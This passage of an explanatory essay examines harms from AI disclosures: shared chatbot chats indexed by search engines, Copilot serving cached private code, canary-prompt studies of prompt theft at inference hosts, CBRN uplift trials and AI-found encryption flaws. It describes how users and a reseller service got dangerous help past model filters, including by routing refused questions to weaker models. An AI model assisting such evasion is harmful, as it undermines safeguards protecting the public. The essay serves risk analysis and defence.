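But people who chose to share a chat may not have understood who could see it. CPO Magazine compares the link to one for a Google Doc, which people create for specific collaborators and expect to stay more or less private. In fact, anyone who searched Google for the part of the address common to all shared chats got a long list of them. According to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*, many users seem to have misunderstood the checkbox or ticked it by accident.

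The contents of the shared ChatGPT conversations suggest that some users did not mean to make them public. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare* lists mental health disclosures, confessions of crimes and proprietary code. Digital Digging describes a user in an Arabic-speaking country who had ChatGPT write a story attacking the president, in a chat that contained enough context to trace the user. It is hard to believe that this person meant to publish it. However, the contents are only indirect evidence of what users understood, and they reveal little about users whose chats were less startling.

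A user's consent also covers only the user. The chats that TechRadar describes included internal evaluations of job applicants, who had not pressed anything.

OpenAI briefly cited the checkbox as a defense, then withdrew the option because it "introduced too many opportunities for folks to accidentally share things".

### Grok and Claude

Three weeks later, the same problem came to light on a larger scale at Elon Musk's company xAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, Grok. They included medical and psychological questions, business details and at least one password. When a user pressed Share, perhaps only to email a chat to themselves, Grok's website published the link where search engines could find it, with no warning and no checkbox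 for search engines. Forbes, which broke the story, contacted two of the users, and neither had known that their chats were public.

The Grok exposure also spread hazardous information. Grok had given one user instructions for making an illegal drug and, in another chat, detailed instructions for assassinating Musk. Anyone could then read these answers without getting past Grok's safeguards.

xAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's request for comment. Digital Digging had earlier noticed Grok chats disappearing quickly from Google, around the time OpenAI was removing its own. If xAI was behind that, the removal was incomplete or did not last.

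OpenAI's checkbox may have protected people, but the two totals do not prove it, since nobody has published how many chats the users of each service shared. Marketers were also discussing how to use shared chats to raise their products in Google's rankings, so some of Grok's may have been advertisements.

On the last weekend of July 2026, Reddit users discovered that a certain search phrase brought up a long list of shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Some contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets, according to *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026). By Monday afternoon the phrase no longer worked, but anyone who had saved the links could still open many of the chats.

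An Anthropic spokesperson defended the feature, telling Nolan that the company does not give search engines a list of shared chats, that nobody can guess the links, and that users who share a conversation are making it publicly accessible. The spokesperson added that third parties may archive it, "like other public web content". That is accurate, but it does not address what users expect sharing to do. Anthropic could have taken down the exposed pages too, although this would have broken links that people had deliberately sent to friends and colleagues.

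These cases weaken the argument that developers learn from one another's incidents. OpenAI's withdrawal of the checkbox was widely reported, and its reasons were public. Yet Grok's chats were on Google three weeks later and Claude's were there a year later, even though Claude had already had the same kind of problem in 2025. Technical obstacles don't explain these later cases, since a website's operator can ask search engines not to list a page.

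### Private code in a search engine's memory

A search engine may store a copy of each page it lists. In 2024, researchers at the AI security company Lasso Security found that an AI assistant could read these cached copies after the owners had hidden the original pages.

Lasso started with one of its own repositories (projects stored on GitHub), which it had briefly made public by mistake. After Lasso made the repository private again, GitHub showed outsiders an error page. ChatGPT sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but could not produce its contents. Microsoft's Copilot could, because Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached the pages while they were public.

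Lasso Security's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) describes how the team searched for GitHub repositories that were no longer publicly accessible but still had pages in Bing's cache. The team used a public log of GitHub activity to list organizations' repositories that had been public at any time in 2024. It kept those that now returned an error and searched Bing for cached pages from them. It found such pages for 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organizations, including Google, Intel and Bing's owner, Microsoft. The pages contained more than 300 access keys and similar secrets.

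Microsoft classified the problem as low severity and called the caching acceptable, but it acted within two weeks. It removed the link to cached pages from Bing's search results and closed the web domain where people could read them. But Copilot could still read the stored pages. On January 14, 2025, after the fix, Lasso asked Copilot for code from a repository that had held a tool for bypassing the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services. Copilot supplied the code, even though GitHub had already removed the repository.

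The fix was partial because Microsoft closed one route to the copies but did not delete them. Microsoft runs both Bing and Copilot, so it could have deleted the cached pages without anyone's permission, which OpenAI could not do with copies in the Wayback Machine. A complete fix would have deleted those pages, or at least made Copilot check that the original was still public before using a copy.

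Lasso concludes that companies should treat data as compromised if it was public even for a moment. This is sensible for an access key, which the owner can replace, but the study does not show that copying is always that quick. Many of the 20,580 repositories may have been public for months before their owners hid them. Lasso also does not report how many hidden repositories had no cached copy, so its figures do not give a copying rate.

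### Two million planted secrets

In late 2026 a study came closer to timing the use of leaked information. HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, planted fake secrets called canaries and waited for someone to use them (Moore 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Each canary is unique and has no legitimate use, so any use of it shows where it leaked.

The leaks that Moore found happened at hosting companies, which run models for others, and at middlemen that pass customers' requests to hosts. None came through a model's answers. The study shows how soon people use a secret once they have it and how long they keep using it. It doesn't measure how often chatbots disclose secrets.

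From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained web links, passwords, references to private code and keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The accounts were empty but recorded every attempt to use them. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each secret went into only one prompt, sent to one provider. Dragos could therefore match each attempt to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

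Thieves had broken into at least three hosting companies, and none knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in dated from mid-July. In the largest, someone stole a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. The thief took every request that Dragos sent in those periods, including some that the host had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived, although no host has confirmed this.

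The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) also describes leaks that needed no break-in. One marketplace sent requests to whichever seller offered the lowest price, and some sellers turned on logging and read the requests. One of them, on a home connection in France, typed in passwords from two prompts by hand.

Many of the leaked prompts included a request for "zero data retention", a setting under which the provider should not store a prompt after processing it. That promise binds only the company that makes it, so a middleman can ignore it, as can a thief who copies requests on arrival.

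OpenRouter, a large service that distributes requests among hosts, responded three days after Dragos published its findings. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company said it had dropped three hosts, withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 model connections and notified customers who might be affected. It also said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

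### From copying to use

*Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the incidents that hosts have publicly confirmed. One host, Phala, reported when its exposure began and ended, which few companies do. An intruder could read requests to one model from midnight on October 21 until 5:35 a.m. on November 8, more than 18 days later. An intruder on the server can copy a prompt as the host processes it, so a fix could only have protected prompts sent afterward. If requests arrived at a steady rate and Phala had shut the intruder out after one day, about 95% of the prompts sent during the exposure would have stayed private.

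At another host, Together AI, an AI coding agent accidentally published an access token in a public GitHub repository. Somebody used the token to download stored samples of customers' prompts, mostly from four days in June and July, and searched them for passwords and keys. The prompts were at risk for as long as the company kept them, whether or not anyone was watching when customers sent them. Deleting old prompts would have limited the damage even if the company never detected the thief.

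Thieves can use a stolen key quickly. Some of the planted AWS keys were in use within hours, and the people holding them made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon, looking for stored files and other secrets and trying to create new accounts that would preserve their access. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a much faster case. A security researcher left fake AWS keys on decoy web servers, and on August 29, 2026, a script running on one machine took seventeen sets of them and tried them within ten seconds. Thieves who collect prompts in bulk may first have to search them for anything worth using, which would slow them down.

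송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that somebody or something opened links in prompts 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent to models from the Chinese company MiniMax.

| What happened to the planted secret | Time after the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves tested stolen AWS keys | Within hours in some cases | The Hacker News |
| A thief used a key planted on October 21 | First on the next day, and still three weeks later | Faisal |
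| Links in prompts to MiniMax models opened | 40 to 130 hours | 송 |
| People in a workplace chat opened a private link | 24 days | The Hacker News |
| A large US provider's software fetched a link | Still more than two months later | Cornelißen |

These times give only the latest point at which a key could have been copied. A thief who used a key on October 22 may have copied it a day earlier. The last recorded use likewise gives only a minimum for how long the copy lasted. The key from October 21 stayed useful for three weeks partly because Dragos left it active to watch. Real owners are often no quicker to cancel their keys, though. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* found in August 2026 that 88% of 10,616 publicly leaked keys still worked.

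The link that people opened after 24 days is the clearest evidence that somebody had kept part of a prompt. Someone posted it in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy. Dragos believes this was a copy of the full prompt, but a log of links alone would have been enough. The people who opened the link may have been investigating Dragos's complaint, which would make their interest less sinister but would not explain why the company still had the link.

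### What the bait could not catch

Software can open a link in a prompt without a person reading the prompt. Dragos found that a Chinese AI lab's systems had fetched the links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Dragos's report did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. On November 24, MiniMax said that its security monitoring had automatically extracted links from some requests and opened some of them. The company has since turned this off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored links, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). It found no sign that third parties had received anything else from the requests it checked.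 If MiniMax is right, no person read many of the opened links, although its software still stored part of what customers had asked it not to keep.

Undercounting is probably the more common error. Moore could detect only people who used a secret, because a thief who only reads a prompt leaves no trace. The number of canaries used is therefore a minimum for the number copied.

Dividing the stolen secrets by the two million prompts would also give a misleading leak rate. The AWS keys from the largest break-in amounted to only about one for every 10,000 prompts, but the thief took everything at that host during those periods. A prompt sent there in late October was almost certain to be copied, while one sent to a secure host may have had no chance of being copied. The simple formula does not handle copying that comes in bursts well.

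Short bursts of copying are also easy to miss. If a thief copies a host's traffic for six hours in a month, a single test at a random moment has less than a 1% chance of falling within those hours. Hourly tests would catch the thief if the thief tried the bait. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep running such checks, which is a better use of canaries than a single study.

Canaries work less well for ordinary personal facts. Thieves try a fake key because they hope to spend somebody else's money with it, and their attempt triggers an alert. A real diagnosis or home address attracts different people, who can read it without being detected. The study therefore gives no typical copying rate for personal facts, and neither do the exposures of shared chats, where software copied everything it could find.

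According to The Hacker News, Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the bait. Those prompts may have included medical histories or plans for a layoff. If a thief was only searching for keys, nobody may have read the prompts yet, but the thief can still read them later.

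## Dangerous technical detail given before a fix

A model that answers a dangerous technical question may give its user information they could not have found on any website, whereas a thief who reads a stranger's prompts learns something the stranger already knew. The harm from the model's answer depends on how much it adds to what the user could already do.

An answer can add a fact, working instructions, troubleshooting help or a new discovery. In home brewing, a harmless example, these could be the temperature that kills yeast, a recipe, an explanation of why a batch turned sour, and a yeast strain nobody has used before. Books and websites cover most of the facts and recipes, but a brewer can't look up what went wrong with one particular batch or a discovery that hasn't been published.

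| What the answer gives | Already public? | What a later fix takes from someone who has the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts | Usually | Nothing |
| Working instructions | Often, though scattered | Very little |
| Troubleshooting help | Rarely | All the help they would have asked for next |
| A new discovery | No | Very little |

Even though an AI's answers cannot be recalled, a fast fix can still limit the harm from troubleshooting help. Someone attempting a difficult procedure may fail many times and return with a new question after each failure, so a developer who closes the account after a week leaves them stuck partway. A fix helps less with instructions and discoveries, because they can fit into a single answer that the user can save.

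### Measuring uplift

Researchers measure uplift by giving some people an AI, leaving others with only the internet, and comparing how well they do. In 2024, the RAND Corporation did this with 15 teams planning biological attacks on paper and found no significant difference. But Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that the models RAND used dated from the summer of 2023.

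Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks.

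| Study | Models tested | Participants and task | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | One unnamed model, before release | 527 non-experts; written attack plans | No material uplift in biology; confirmed uplift only for radiological plans | Experts judged the plans, and nobody carried them out |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly models from the first half of 2025 | 57 novices; biology problems on a computer | Over 17% right with AI, about 5% without | Odds of a right answer 2.6 to 6.9 times as high with AI |
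| Hong and colleagues | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 153 novices; laboratory work | 5.2% finished the main tasks with AI, 6.6% without | AI could have cut the completion rate to a quarter or raised it 2.6-fold |

A model can give good answers without providing material uplift. Experts in the Amazon study rated the model's instruction as expert-level about equally often for chemical plans (69%) and radiological ones (68%). But only radiological plans met the study's standard for material uplift, which required the model to clearly improve plans both when people started from scratch and when they revised a plan they had already written. People working on chemical plans could presumably find much of the same information with a search engine.

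The developer then trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had worked, updated its filters and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the threshold. Because this happened before release, only the study's participants had received the dangerous answers. People who favor prevention would like every such flaw to be found this way, but that depends on testers thinking of the right questions.

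With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a large effect of roughly 3.4-fold. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure compares odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI.

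AI gave the novices no advantage on one set of problems, for which the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the task. People with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, a difference too small to be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, where AI would have helped most. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions contained mistakes and the models sometimes refused to help. But if this explanation is right, part of an AI's uplift comes from finding the right public document, and that part disappears when the reader already has the document.

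Nearly 90% of the participants who had AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safeguards hardly reduced dangerous use. This conclusion may be too strong, because some participants may never have asked anything the developers meant to block.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Earlier laboratory studies, including *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) from Los Alamos National Laboratory, were small or short. Hong and colleagues gave their novices 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The tasks modeled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Participants received only safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial measured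 what they could do rather than what the public could get from them.

The main result is based on the nine people who finished the three central tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had expected many more to finish. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements favor AI slightly. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. People with AI also got further through almost every stage of the work. In a later analysis of all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely for these models and users.

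The same generation of models helped so much more with on-screen tasks partly because a project fails if any one of its steps fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has ten steps and that a novice has a 60% chance of completing each, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Suppose AI raises the chance to 95% for the three steps that involve only reading and planning. In a test of those three steps alone, the success rate would rise from 22% to 86%. The chance of finishing the whole project would rise to 0.95³ × 0.6⁷, or about 2.4%. That is four times as high, but a trial with 75 people in each group would probably produce about two successes with AI and zero or one without it, too few to reliably detect the difference.

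Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong, or not know what to ask it next. Some of what they need is easier to show than to describe. The groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the group with AI came to think it helped them less, while the group without it grew more convinced it would have helped.

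In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026) challenged the idea that poor manual skill explained most of the failures. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA on a computer and then assemble them in the laboratory. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces, but only 12 (21%) completed the task. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans read the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a method that could work. If all 12 successes were among those 29, the success rate for the laboratory work was about 41%.

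This may overstate how well the others would have done, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. But the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A better chatbot may not make up for a lack of practical skill, though developers are trying to eliminate wrong advice. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

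MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument that weapons depend on unwritten skill was about nuclear weapons. In biology, *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak defense because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves cell culture, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor. That high rate lowers the uplift an AI can provide, but it offers little reassurance because it means the task was easier than experts had thought.

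The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence mixed and suggests that AI helps more with digital analysis than with laboratory work. It also cites research in which current models accurately guided a user through rebuilding a live virus from manufactured DNA. Accurate guidance doesn't mean a novice would succeed, but it removes one of the explanations for why novices failed in 2025.

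### Acting before the proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its danger threshold, though it had not established that it had. Its trials had shown that the model notably helped people plan how to acquire biological weapons, and Zhang and colleagues say this contributed to the decision. They also note that earlier trials of this kind were very small, some with only eight to ten participants.

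Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that older models such as Opus 4 were clearly too weak to help a skilled scientist with dangerous research, so their safeguards mostly aimed to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company can no longer rule out that its current models could help such a scientist, so it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology, "out of an abundance of caution".

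Waiting for proof that a filter is needed would be a poor policy because only one of the two possible mistakes can be corrected. The developer can loosen an unnecessary filter a week later, and the scientists it obstructed can get their answers then. But if a model released without a necessary filter has already given out dangerous instructions, adding the filter later can't take them back. Proof is also slow. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared the following February, by which time the developers had released newer models.

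This argument justifies acting on weaker evidence, but it does not justify every restriction. A filter that delays vaccine research can also do irreversible harm, because people may fall ill in the meantime. Anthropic responds by offering its most capable biology tools to users whose identity and institution it has checked. This follows the selective approach Lewis and colleagues recommended for researchers in 2018, but it lets a company decide which scientists to trust.

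### Weeks of answers about bird flu

Anthropic's report also describes a case where the safeguards did not cover every model. In May 2026, the company discovered that a researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude had been using the AI to plan experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all the conversations were with two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

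Like the earlier H5N1 experiments, the work could help either health agencies or an attacker. Claude helped design the study, analyze data, prioritize experiments and write up the research. Anthropic judged that the uplift was limited and mostly clerical. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but its judgment fits what others have found about older models, and the company did not have to publish the case.

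After its investigation, Anthropic banned the account and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The ban prevents further help with the experiments but cannot take back the answers already given. The exposure lasted at least several weeks, though Anthropic gives no exact dates. The research appeared to be at a very early stage, but the data suggested that the group probably had physical access to the virus. Nobody has reported any harm from the answers.

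In another case that month, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a service that gave scientists unauthorized access to AI models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit material from the same research. The service also began sending other companies' models, which had weaker safeguards, the questions that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) notes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic did not reveal whether another company's model answered. One developer's fix can thus move a dangerous question to another developer, much as the unilateralist's curse would suggest.

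The filters interfered little or not at all in three more cases. In one, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. The proposed experiments would have weakened a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two cases involved toxins that scientists could develop into medicines or poisons. Anthropic had designed its filters to keep novices away from known weapons, whereas the users in these cases were skilled scientists studying new substances.

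Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers in the five cases meant harm, and the cases should not be assumed to be weapons programs. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. He also said that scientists may evade a company's restrictions simply because they want the best tools. This uncertainty matters to the dispute over fast fixes, because a developer cannot respond quickly to a dangerous disclosure if it needs weeks of messages to recognize the danger.

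### Weaknesses that nobody had published

All of these biology cases involve help with problems that many scientists already study. In 2026, AI also found information that, as far as anyone knows, was not public. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics and not in any one program, they have existed for as long as people have used these methods. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

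A newly discovered weakness in widely used encryption is an almost pure case of hazardous new information. It gives an attacker an ability that no search engine could have provided, and using it requires computers rather than a laboratory. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the two companies reported their findings to the US government and consulted officials "on what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithm and will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They have also restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards so that their models do not help others develop new attacks.

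They did disclose what defenders most needed to know. The weaknesses do not affect the replacement methods that the US standards agency NIST has already published, which are designed to resist future quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

Anthropic had been more open a few months earlier, in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a newly designed digital signature scheme and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them could help cryptographers without exposing anyone's data. The company seems to decide case by case, based on who could be hurt.

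*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling US officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused, and the joint statement announced no pause.

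The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser replied in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that researchers should disclose such findings carefully but should not slow down. She argued that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI concede much of this when they point out that American labs are not the only ones doing research. The two companies also found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which suggests that others could too.

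If others will find the same weaknesses, secrecy can protect systems only temporarily. Suppose other groups would discover them at an average rate of s times a year, independently of one another. The chance that none of them has found the weaknesses after T years is e^(−sT), by the same reasoning as for copies of a leaked file. The two companies expect to finish moving their systems in seven months. At an average of one discovery every two years, there is about a 75% chance that nobody else finds the weaknesses in that time. At two a year, the chance is about 31%. Much of the internet will take longer to switch, and even at the slower rate, the chance that nobody else finds the weaknesses within three years is only 22%.

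The rates are invented, and the real one may be rising as models improve. Goldwasser's argument establishes that if rediscovery is likely, a permanent secret is impossible and pausing research mainly leaves it to others. But the calculation shows that a delay can still be very valuable if defenders use it. Even then, new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, because whoever learns the method later can read them.

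By making the announcement, the companies also revealed to other researchers that a weakness exists, that it lies in the mathematics and that the newer standards do not share it. Bostrom's imaginary Szilard faced the same difficulty when he had to explain to his colleagues why they should keep quiet. The companies could hardly have avoided revealing this much, since few organizations will replace their encryption at great expense without being told that the old kind is weak.

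### The bird flu papers of 2011

In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan separately created versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

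The journals held the papers while the argument continued, and in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work. In February, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, supporting full publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and of Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The pause lasted until January 2013.

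The board reversed its advice for several reasons. The revised papers made the risks and benefits clearer, and the board no longer thought the data would immediately help someone cause harm. It also accepted that the details could help with monitoring wild birds. The US government had failed to find a practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health officials who needed them, so the choice was in effect between publishing them in full and withholding them from almost everyone.

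Withholding the cryptographic findings is easier to justify than withholding the flu details. Health agencies needed the flu details, so secrecy hurt defenders as well as any attacker. A bank can replace its encryption without knowing how an attack on it works. Secrecy about the encryption flaws can also end once most organizations have switched, whereas nobody could name a date after which the flu details would be harmless.

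The dispute offers less guidance for a chatbot's answers. AI developers can check who a user is before a model answers, which gives them the selective access that the government could not arrange in 2012, but they don't have the time for review that the journals had. The journals held the papers for months while committees met and the researchers revised them, and the board could change its mind because the details were still unpublished. A model answers within seconds, usually without anyone reviewing the answer before the user sees it.

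## Making disclosed information useless

Nobody can take back information a model has disclosed, but people can sometimes make it useless. After a bank replaces a card, for example, a thief who knows the old number can no longer buy anything with it. This remedy changes what the information can be used for rather than the AI system, so it can help people even when a fix to the system comes too late for them. How well it works depends on the kind of information.

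| Information | Who must act | How long it takes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access keys and passwords | The owner | Minutes to cancel, sometimes days to replace everywhere | Files already copied, and any new access the thief created |
| Software flaws | The programmers who maintain the software, then everyone who uses it | Days or months to write a patch, often months more to install it | Unpatched systems and earlier break-ins |
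| Phone numbers and home addresses | The person, who must change the number or move | About a day for a number, months for a home | Harm done before the change, and the risk that the new details leak |
| Trade secrets | The company, which must develop something better | Months or years | The time a rival has saved |
| Health facts and private confessions | Employers, insurers, relatives and anyone else who could use them against the person | Years, if it happens at all | Everyone who knows still knows |
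| Genetic data | Nobody can change it; others can only decline to use it | No end | Facts about the person and their relatives, for life |
| Weapons knowledge | Governments, suppliers of materials, health agencies | Years, and perhaps never for some weapons | The knowledge, and any way around the barriers |

The times are approximate, and cases in the same row can differ a lot. A secret plan to buy another company loses most of its value on the day the company announces it, while a secret manufacturing process may matter for decades. Some information can be made useless, but doing so is hardly worth it. Robb could make his leaked address useless by moving, but that would cost him far more than the keyboard was worth.

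The further down the table the information is, the less the person it describes can do to make it useless. Someone facing blackmail over a confession can weaken the threat by telling their family first. Disclosing an illness first doesn't help a patient whose prospective employer would rather not hire anyone who has it. Genetic data may even become more revealing as scientists learn to interpret more of it.

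A place near the top of the table does not mean the harm is small. One stolen key can open a million medical records.

### Cancelling one leaked key

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot to find a bug and pastes in a file that contains a key to the company's cloud storage. On Monday morning, a thief who is copying the chatbot host's traffic gets the key. By noon the thief has downloaded 4,000 customer files and created a new user account on the company's system. The company finds out on Thursday and has five things to do:

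1. Detect the leak. The first sign might be an alert about requests from an unfamiliar country, or a warning from the host. Until then the company has no reason to act.
2. Cancel the key. An administrator switches it off, which takes about a minute, and the cloud service rejects it from then on.
3. Replace it. The company's own programs used the same key, so they stop working until someone gives each of them a new one.
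4. Search the logs. The search has to start on Monday, when the key leaked, because one that starts on Thursday would miss both the downloads and the new account.
5. Remove the thief's new access. If the company overlooks the account, the thief can return without the old key.

The last step guards against a real risk, since thieves tried to use the planted keys that The Hacker News describes to add users. The company should also replace any passwords that the stolen key could have exposed.

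It could install the new key everywhere before cancelling the old one, which avoids an interruption but gives the thief more time.

None of this recovers the 4,000 files. The cloud service checks the key whenever someone requests a file, but nothing checks it when the thief opens a copy on their own computer, so cancelling the key protects only what the thief has not yet downloaded. If the logs do not record downloads, the company has to assume that the thief has everything the key could open.

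The stolen files may also belong further down the table than the key did, because secrets that are easy to revoke often protect information that is hard to revoke. Any passwords in the files can be cancelled, but customers' addresses and diagnoses cannot.

### Keys that still work years later

Many owners don't cancel their leaked keys. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding such leaks, retests keys and passwords it found in public code on GitHub and confirmed as working in 2022. According to its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of them still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026. Owners therefore cancelled at most about one in twelve of the remaining keys and passwords during that year. At that pace, the number still working would take more than seven years to halve.

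Newer leaks follow a similar pattern. GitGuardian found that 66% of the keys leaked in 2023 still worked, as did 70% of those leaked in 2024 and 77% of those leaked in 2025. If owners behave much the same from year to year, most who cancel a leaked key do so within a year, and a key that still works after that will probably keep working for much longer.

The figures leave out the owners who acted fastest, because GitGuardian counted only keys that still worked when it first tested them. They also leave out many passwords that GitGuardian cannot test. Truffle Security similarly found that 88% of another set of leaked corporate keys still worked, though it sells a product similar to GitGuardian's.

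GitGuardian blames the delay on fear of outages. If nobody knows which programs depend on an old key, cancelling it might shut down the company's website, while leaving it active does no visible harm until a thief uses it.

AI tools are probably adding to the backlog. GitGuardian found 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Code that programmers wrote with Anthropic's assistant Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the average rate, although the assistant's users may be less experienced than other programmers.

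Some of these keys end up in training data. *Secrets Sprawl Statistics 2026* (Cankurt, 2026) credits Truffle Security with finding 221,303 working keys in public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. A model trained on these datasets could memorize a key and give it to a stranger. The owner can easily and completely remove this danger by canceling the key, which makes it useless even if the model can still recite it. No one has to retrain the model, and the cancellation also covers copies that people have already downloaded.

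Better still, a key can expire by itself. Long-lived secrets account for 60% of the security policy breaches that GitGuardian records. A key that lasts an hour would expire before most thieves tried it, even if its owner never heard of the leak. It would not stop the fastest thieves, who try stolen keys within seconds.

### Patching a flaw everywhere

To make a disclosed software flaw useless, the programmers who maintain the software have to write a patch, and then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Copilot was an easy case because Microsoft could patch its own servers. If a chatbot explains how to break into a program that runs on a million office computers, its developer can stop it from repeating the explanation within a day, but the explanation stays useful until the people in charge of those computers have patched them.

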